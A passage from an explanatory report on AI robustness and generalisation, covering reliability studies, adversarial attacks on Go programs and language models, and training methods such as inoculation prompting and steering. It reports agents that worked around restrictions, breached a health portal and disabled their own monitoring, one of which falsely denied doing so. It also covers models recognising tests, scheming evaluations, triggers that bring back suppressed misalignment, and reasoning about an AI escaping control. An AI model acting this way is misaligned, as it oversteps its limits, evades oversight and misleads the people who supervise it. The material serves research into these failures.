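The formula suits a single system with a known use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects a universal product of factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because their importance depends on how the harm comes about. An average also hides rare disasters. Like the formula, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the result, but it leaves this figure out of its overall reliability score because an agent that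 behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so thousands could fail together.

### Reliability on easy tasks and long ones

The best current models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It put the questions in groups of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

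| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 attempts on a group correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Newer versions did much better, so $f$ can fall quickly. The team chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the table overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

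Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which barely improved on GAIA. The most capable models broke the fewest rules, but larger models were often less consistent from one attempt to the next.

That last result is less worrying than it seems, because a model can become less consistent by starting to solve tasks it used to fail. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, so a model that always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This inconsistency does less harm if people check every result, but they may stop checking after a few successes.

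Small error rates add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing one of about 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes it feasible to assign tasks about ten times as long, but if people do so, the same share of tasks will fail as before.

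Real agents can sometimes correct their errors, but *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that they rarely recovered after the first one. Their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third. Larger open models were more reliable per step, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that model rankings by success rate differed substantially between short tasks and very long ones.

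*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested how agents cope with faulty tools by making as many as 60% of tool calls fail or respond slowly. Models could still usually complete a task at least once in three attempts, but they succeeded on all three much less often. Models that scored higher without the faults did not always cope better with them.

### The weak point in superhuman Go programs

These tests use faults and questions that nobody tailored to the model under test. An attacker searches for inputs on which a particular system fails, so $u$ and $f$ can both be close to 1 for the decisions under attack, even if they are tiny on average.

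Go is a good test of whether great ability removes such weak points, because programs play it far better than people, each move has a limited number of legal replies, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, letting it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version.

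An adversarial program beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo failed to recognise the danger. Letting KataGo search more helped only partly. It still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to surpass people. Human experts learned this strategy and used it against several other superhuman programs.

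Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. They also built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training effort, as a share of the defender's |
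|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | not given |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | not given |

The added examples stopped the original adversary completely. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers it had trained against. But new attackers beat both programs, usually with another version of the ring attack. A person who understands the attack can recognise all these versions, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only an opponent with the same blind spots.

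The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% win rate shows. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute, so the team thinks that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. KataGo is also a narrow program that cannot understand a written warning, whereas a general-purpose model might apply one to every version of the ring. The results show that superhuman average performance is not enough to prevent serious weaknesses, but they do not show that more general ability would never help.

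### Comparing the slopes

Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, proposed measuring how fast robustness and capability each improve as systems grow. The gap between the two widens if robustness improves more slowly, stays the same if both improve at the same rate, and eventually closes if robustness improves faster.

He and his colleagues considered three futures. They counted robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. In the best case, researchers solve it before AI transforms the economy and society. If they solve it only afterwards, then until then they must protect vulnerable systems from outside attackers and protect the helper models used in training from the systems they train. If they never solve it, even a system with good aims could be tricked into doing harm. States might then rely on threats of retaliation, which work badly when it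 is hard to identify the attacker.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes with model size. They attacked language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without special training, larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack on the spam task than one with 124 million.

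The team then trained models on attacked examples and measured how much computing effort $A$ an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after a defender had spent an effort $B$ on training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope $s$ corresponds to

$$A\propto B^{\,s}.$$

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep up without matching the defender's increases in effort. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled their effort would force the attacker only to double theirs. But larger models took more effort to attack for a given amount of defensive training. If that trend continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more effort than defending them.

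Larger models also generalised better, but only to attacks similar to those they had trained on. After training on attacks at the end of a text, they resisted attacks placed 90% of the way through it, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted attacks at the beginning.

These slopes compare attack with defence, whereas Gleave proposed comparing robustness with capability. The models are also much smaller than current ones, and companies combine this kind of training with filters and other safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues come closer to Gleave's comparison and found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but they deliberately left out adversarial attacks. The existing measurements do not show which of the three futures to expect.

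### When people trust the wrong answers

The harm also depends on which decisions people hand over to a model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is strictly better. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

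In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. From 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, they modelled how people's expectations change, then used this to simulate which questions people would trust each language model to answer. More capable language models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but those such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones when the consequences were serious, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

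The loss from a wrong answer determines how reliable a model must be to be worth using. If a right answer gains the user 1 unit and a wrong answer loses them $c$, the model is worth using only if its chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. For $c=19$, this is 95%. A user who believes that a model is 97% reliable will use it, but if the true figure is 90%, they will lose 1 unit per answer on average. With a weaker model that they rightly distrust, they lose nothing because they don't use it.

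People still have many opportunities to misjudge more recent models. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of simple question and found that the ones easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

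Testing a model on similar questions may not help much either. For each of the 12 best models, most groups that contained any failures had them on only one of the four questions. A user could try the other three and reasonably conclude that the model had mastered the task.

A model could help by reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better. But a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence would match perfectly without helping anyone decide which answers to check. Newer models' confidence also separated successes from failures better on customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on GAIA. These studies did not repeat the experiment on people's expectations, so they do not show whether current users are still overconfident.

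### Inconsistent mistakes and systematic ones

A model that fails differently on each attempt presents a different danger from one that makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of error models make. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

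Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The team calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model always picks the same wrong option.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions lead to longer reasoning, but this does not explain the whole effect. Among answers to the same question, the longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, though about as accurate. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

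Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This doesn't mean that capable models make more inconsistent errors in total. Suppose a small model has 30 units of error from bias (consistent error) and 30 from variance (inconsistent error), and a large one has 5 and 15. The share due to variance rises from 50% to 75%, but the error from variance halves.

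The 2026 results support the finding that better models fail more consistently on easy questions. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra would fail all four attempts at 2.1% of Kelly and colleagues' questions and get mixed results on only 0.4%, so its few errors on these questions are mostly systematic. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 16.4% and 31%.

Developers can reduce inconsistent errors by combining several answers. In the Hot Mess experiments, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for a science question, but it can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a file. Systematic errors are more useful to an attacker, who can find one and exploit it repeatedly, as KataGo's opponents did.

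The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers thought training had rewarded the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on a faulty reward will not steadily pursue a wrong goal.

### Unintended actions in 2026

Agents have already caused minor harm outside the laboratory. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

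This could be a failure of generalisation. A model that learned to get past technical obstacles, such as a missing file, may treat a deliberate restriction as one more obstacle. But if training also rewarded getting round restrictions, the reward was faulty and better generalisation would not have helped. The behaviour alone does not show which happened.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The model may have treated a real site as part of a test, which would be a clear case of distribution shift. Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's most capable model by then, so the incident had more to do with the model's access than with its capability.

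OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*'s *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A breach alone does not establish whether an agent misunderstood its limits, ignored them or never received suitable ones, and only the first is clearly a problem of generalisation.

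*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. They seem to have generalised too much rather than too little, extending a permission well beyond what people meant. One agent then falsely denied what it had done, which a misunderstood instruction doesn't explain. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

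The number of known incidents does not show whether models are becoming less safe. It could rise because people use more agents (a higher $N$), because each agent fails more often (a higher $u$ or $f$), or because companies look harder for failures, which changes only how many failures people know about.

### Fragility as a safeguard

Fragility can also prevent harm. A system whose goal is to escape human control might need to get 100 unfamiliar steps right in a row. At 95% reliability per step, it has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. Making the system better at unfamiliar tasks without correcting its goal would make it far more dangerous.

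METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a practical reason to take this argument seriously. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

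METR's judgement concerns capability in general, of which coping with unfamiliar situations is only one part. Fragility is also an unreliable safeguard. Even at 95% reliability per step, a system that could retry unnoticed would have about a 95% chance of completing the 100-step plan at least once in 500 independent attempts. Its failed attempts could also do damage. The same fragility affects systems with good aims, including any monitors people rely on to stop a bad one.

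The argument is strongest against improving ability alone. A system that generalised fully robustly would also keep to its intended aim, so the danger is that skills become robust before aims do. Slutzky and colleagues found in their experiments that safe behaviour generalised less well than ability, which makes that order plausible. Deliberately leaving systems fragile would not prevent this for long, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make their agents reliable on unfamiliar work.

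## Training methods that aim at robust generalisation

Developers can try to make a system cope with unfamiliar situations by changing the training objective, the training examples, or what the model learns from those examples. Researchers developed the first approach mainly on image classifiers, where every picture has a correct label and success means accuracy. Work on the third mostly concerns conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or gives dangerous advice, which may not improve when accuracy does.

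### Protecting the worst-off group

A network trained on the waterbird images can neglect the few waterbirds on land at almost no cost to its average loss. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the images, tested a method that prevents this. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

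Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $G$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so waterbirds on land soon count for much more than their 1.2% share of the images.

On its own, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%. The gain was limited because a large network can memorise its whole training set, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little signal from the worst one. Adding a penalty on large parameters to discourage memorisation raised the worst group's accuracy to 84.6%, with an average of 96.6%. The same penalty with ordinary training reduced the worst group's accuracy to 21.3%, so the improvement depended on using the method and the penalty together.

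Group DRO requires developers to know which groups matter and to label the training examples by group. It would not have helped with the hospital X-rays until someone suspected that the network was identifying hospitals. It also protects only against new mixtures of the chosen groups, not against examples that belong to none of them, such as a gull on a city street.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did better with a simpler method. They trained a network normally, then retrained only its last layer on a small set of images drawn equally from each group. Accuracy on the worst group reached 92.9%. The network had therefore learned useful features of the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Some of those features probably came from earlier training on a large collection of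 photographs.

These results all concern accuracy on tasks where the correct label is undisputed, such as whether a gull is a waterbird. To apply the same methods to values, developers would have to list the kinds of situation that matter and decide on the right conduct in each.

### Features that hold across environments

Another way to change the objective is to look for features whose relation to the answer stays the same everywhere. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 80% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and its label does not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) expresses the idea as

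$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

$\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ turns the features into an answer, and $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The condition requires the same $w$ to be the best choice in every environment. Grass fails this condition because the ideal weight for it differs between the two countries.

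The team tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The model trained the ordinary way classified 17.1% of the test digits correctly, and the model trained with the invariant method classified 66.9% correctly. A model using only shape could score at most 75%, because the team had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits.

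Invariant risk minimisation needs enough suitably varied training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the method can fail even in a simple linear model unless there are more environments than unreliable features. In more complex models, it can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data.

Comparisons between such methods were also unreliable, because researchers used different networks and tuned them with different amounts of care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, built a common test called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). A typical task is to train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then classify sketches. No specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average across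 seven datasets.

The idea behind invariance may still be sound, since it clearly helped when the link between colour and label was reversed, but the benefit did not carry over to a broad range of image tasks. Part of the difficulty is that a method may work well with the right penalty strength, but developers have to choose that strength without seeing the environment in which they will use the system.

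In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues tested 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. They were somewhat more positive about progress over ordinary training, but the largest gains often came from pretraining and from adding altered copies of the training images. No method was consistently best across datasets and kinds of shift.

### Larger and more varied pretraining

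Training on varied data can make a model much more robust. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, matched a standard classifier's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60.2% right, compared with 25.2% for the standard classifier. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness.

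Those images came from the web, which contains many sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained CLIP models on large datasets from which they had removed either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings. They concluded that much of CLIP's usual performance came from training examples in the same style as the test images. Large-scale pretraining had widened the range of familiar inputs but had not solved out-of-distribution generalisation.

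This distinction hardly matters to a developer who only needs a system to recognise sketches. It matters more for rare hazards and situations that do not exist yet, because nobody can collect examples of them in advance. These results also concern only accuracy, not whether a model acts on what it knows about people's values.

### Adversarial training

Instead of waiting for rare inputs to turn up, developers can generate difficult ones. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimised

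$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. For each image, the algorithm searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of normal images and 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on normal images to 87.3%. This drop fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, because the network has to give up fragile features that help with normal images.

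More data and computing power have since improved the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks. They predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling. People's accuracy on the attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because some of the attacks changed what the picture showed. The remaining gap is large for a task with only ten categories.

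Protection also depends on which attacks $\Delta$ includes. The defended Go programs and Howe and colleagues' language models both remained vulnerable to attacks that their training had not covered. When the attacks are jailbreaks, adversarial training shapes how the model behaves, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

### Broader examples of good conduct

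Developers can also broaden a language model's safety training by adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to accept being switched off or whether to hide a mistake, and placing these decisions in many different settings. Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun, but the researchers already knew that the position was the problem. Knowing what to vary is much harder in training meant to teach honesty.

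Choosing the examples carefully can help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. They mixed harmless conversations into training sets known to cause emergent misalignment. Random conversations had only a moderate effect and made the model's answers less coherent. The team then gave each conversation $d$ a score,

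$$s_d=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}.$$

$L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the answer, $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of an aligned model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An answer with losses of 3 and 1 scores almost 2, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1 scores about 0.1. An aligned model would readily give a high-scoring answer, and a misaligned one would not. Many of the high-scoring answers were refusals, which the team removed because they led to incoherent answers elsewhere. Training on the remaining high-scoring answers gave the best overall results of the methods tested.

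Adding good examples to the training data can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the usual questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

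| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the normal questions would have thought both models nearly harmless. Training GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better. With the Python format, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

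Broader training can have side effects too. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports that training models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

### Learning to recognise the test

Safety training that resembles safety tests creates a further risk. Written scenarios often share signs such as an invented company or an incriminating email left in plain view, and a model could learn to behave well only when these signs are present. This would be an example of the conditional safety that Ebtekar and colleagues described.

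Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence of the risk. Anthropic had trained the model on situations like those in its blackmail tests, and its 2025 system card reported that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased moderately in some cases. The training is a plausible but unproven cause of the model's awareness, because a more capable model may notice artificial scenarios anyway.

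Varying the style of the examples should make such signs less useful. Developers can also keep some tests very different from anything in training. In Anthropic's work with ethical advice, the training conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the improvement is harder to attribute to the model recognising a familiar kind of scenario.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

Suppose a model's training data includes many examples of an agent refusing to delete a log file. The examples fit the rule "never delete logs" and also the rule "don't hide your actions from the people supervising you". The rules differ on whether the agent may edit a log, and on whether it may delete old logs when a supervisor asks. An explanation in the training data can make clear which rule the examples illustrate.

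Kutasov and colleagues found that adding ethical reasons to examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct much more than the examples alone. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They taught models written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

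The remaining 0.4% included serious failures. The models also often reasoned that they were being tested, and the team showed that this awareness reduced covert action. The improvement in real use could therefore be smaller than the measured fall from 13% to 0.4%. Still, both studies found that conduct improved in situations that differed from the training examples.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers cannot remove bad behaviour from the training data, because they can't identify it or because the same examples teach something useful. In October 2025, two teams proposed training the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is in use.

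In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. When they trained GPT-4.1 on the answers alone, it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They argue that the instruction works by making the Spanish predictable. As with the bird images, a training example changes a model less when the model already gives the right output a high probability. If the probability of Spanish is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the initial push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters remain hard to predict, so the model still learns to use them.

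The wording therefore has to make the model predict the behaviour. An instruction unrelated to insecure code did not prevent emergent misalignment, while "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced it in three settings. The team also taught a smaller model that "Alice" speaks in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. After this training, the previously meaningless names worked as inoculation prompts.

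Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. Three taught bad behaviour: cheating on programming tests, agreeing with users' wrong answers and writing abusive replies. The fourth affected only accuracy. Restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings in the training data but tended to have lower ones in the test data. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews more highly recovered most of the accuracy it had lost by relying on this correlation.

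In the programming experiment, every training solution was a cheat that worked only for the visible test. With the two best instructions, the model still wrote correct programs more often after training than before, probably because it still learned from the cheats how to format code and follow requests. But small changes in an instruction's wording could matter a great deal. On the sycophancy task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

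### Where inoculation leaks

A model trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behaviour when given the inoculation instruction. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, fine-tuning on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography led GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a certain formatting cue was present. When the team inoculated the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. It rose to nearly 100% when they put the instruction back.

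Other instructions also triggered the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revived more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did.

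Inoculation leaves less misalignment behind when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Instructions that were only similar had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. However, the benefit did not appear in every model.

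This matters for real products because Anthropic has used inoculation to train its own models, and it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in them. An ordinary user is unlikely to type the exact training instruction by accident, but an attacker might search for one that works.

Researchers are testing several ways to improve on inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes further training that teaches an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt returns. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds examples of the model reporting on itself to the training data. In GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on unpopular artistic tastes, this reduced misalignment more than inoculation or ordinary good examples did. Combining it with inoculation also weakened the triggers that inoculation leaves behind, but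 it can require 50% more training examples.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prevent accidental triggers by inventing a symbol that ordinary prompts would never contain. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when this symbol is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice marked with the symbol.

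Without the symbol, the model's average misalignment on unfamiliar tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained without the special documents. The model still learned harmless features of the data, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation did at least as well, and the benefit did not hold reliably for models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning also still brought back some of the misbehaviour.

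### Removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning

Developers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. If a direction $v$ of length 1 represents an unwanted concept and $h$ is the activity at some point in the model, they can remove the concept by replacing $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes directions that represent unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, so the model has to fit the examples without using them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* that the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold in models trained on insecure code, without making them worse at the training task. It needs no new data, but someone must first find the directions and judge which ones are unwanted.

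Preventative steering, by contrast, adds the unwanted direction during training, so that $h'=h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and stops adding it when the model is used. As with inoculation, the unwanted trait is already present, so the training examples create less pressure to learn it. Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an "evil" direction was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment when models learned from examples. In reinforcement learning, however, it could stop a model from learning the task at all.

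Suppressing one trait can also change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on made-up answers while adding a direction associated with hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how strongly the models still hallucinated.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | The same, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
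|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering did far more to restore refusals than to reduce hallucination. The training data had probably weakened the refusals, and steering may have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy, however, raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, though another safety test showed a slight improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be due to chance. The models' general knowledge scores changed little, so testing ability alone would have missed the large changes in behaviour.

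### Armstrong's value-generalisation programme

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and co-founder of Aligned AI, doubts that more data and a series of patches will give AI systems a reliable grasp of values. In 2026, he proposed a research programme to deliberately build what he calls value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before.

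He argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Biologists could discard vitalism, the idea of a special life force, when they found better explanations. But an AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't discard the concept of suffering when its picture of the world changes. It has to work out what the concept now covers, which it can't do through experiments alone.

The programme develops Armstrong's earlier work on concept extrapolation. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he compared concept extrapolation to how physicists' idea of energy changed with relativity but remained clearly continuous with the old one.

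The first stage is to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to values. A coffee-making robot should stop for a vase in its path but not for new wallpaper in the kitchen. Even a system that only stopped at the right moments would be useful.

In the second stage, the system works out which values and concepts apply, so that it can ask a person a sensible question. Armstrong tested this on Claude by describing someone who grabs a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and denies that he is human. Claude defended the fellow's humanity and mentioned the story of Diogenes presenting a plucked chicken as Plato's "featherless biped", but did not consider that the fellow might be a chicken. The word "fellow" makes this a trick question, and one prompt is little evidence about models in general, but the example illustrates how a misleading description can lead a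 system to apply the wrong concept.

The third stage is to extend values correctly with less and less human help, while checking and revising the result. Armstrong eventually aims for what he calls a pre-aligned AI, whose moral concepts are tied to its factual ones. Such a system might at first help a fraudster polish emails, but it would refuse to continue once it had learned enough about the world to recognise that real people were losing money.

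All three stages concern values, but the public account so far describes what the system should do more than how it would do it. Armstrong reports promising early results, including on goal misgeneralisation, and plans to test each stage, but is keeping some of the method private. The first stage faces a known obstacle, since established ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs helped little in CoinRun. The last stage depends on a connection between understanding and motivation that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

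### Agents that look things up and adapt

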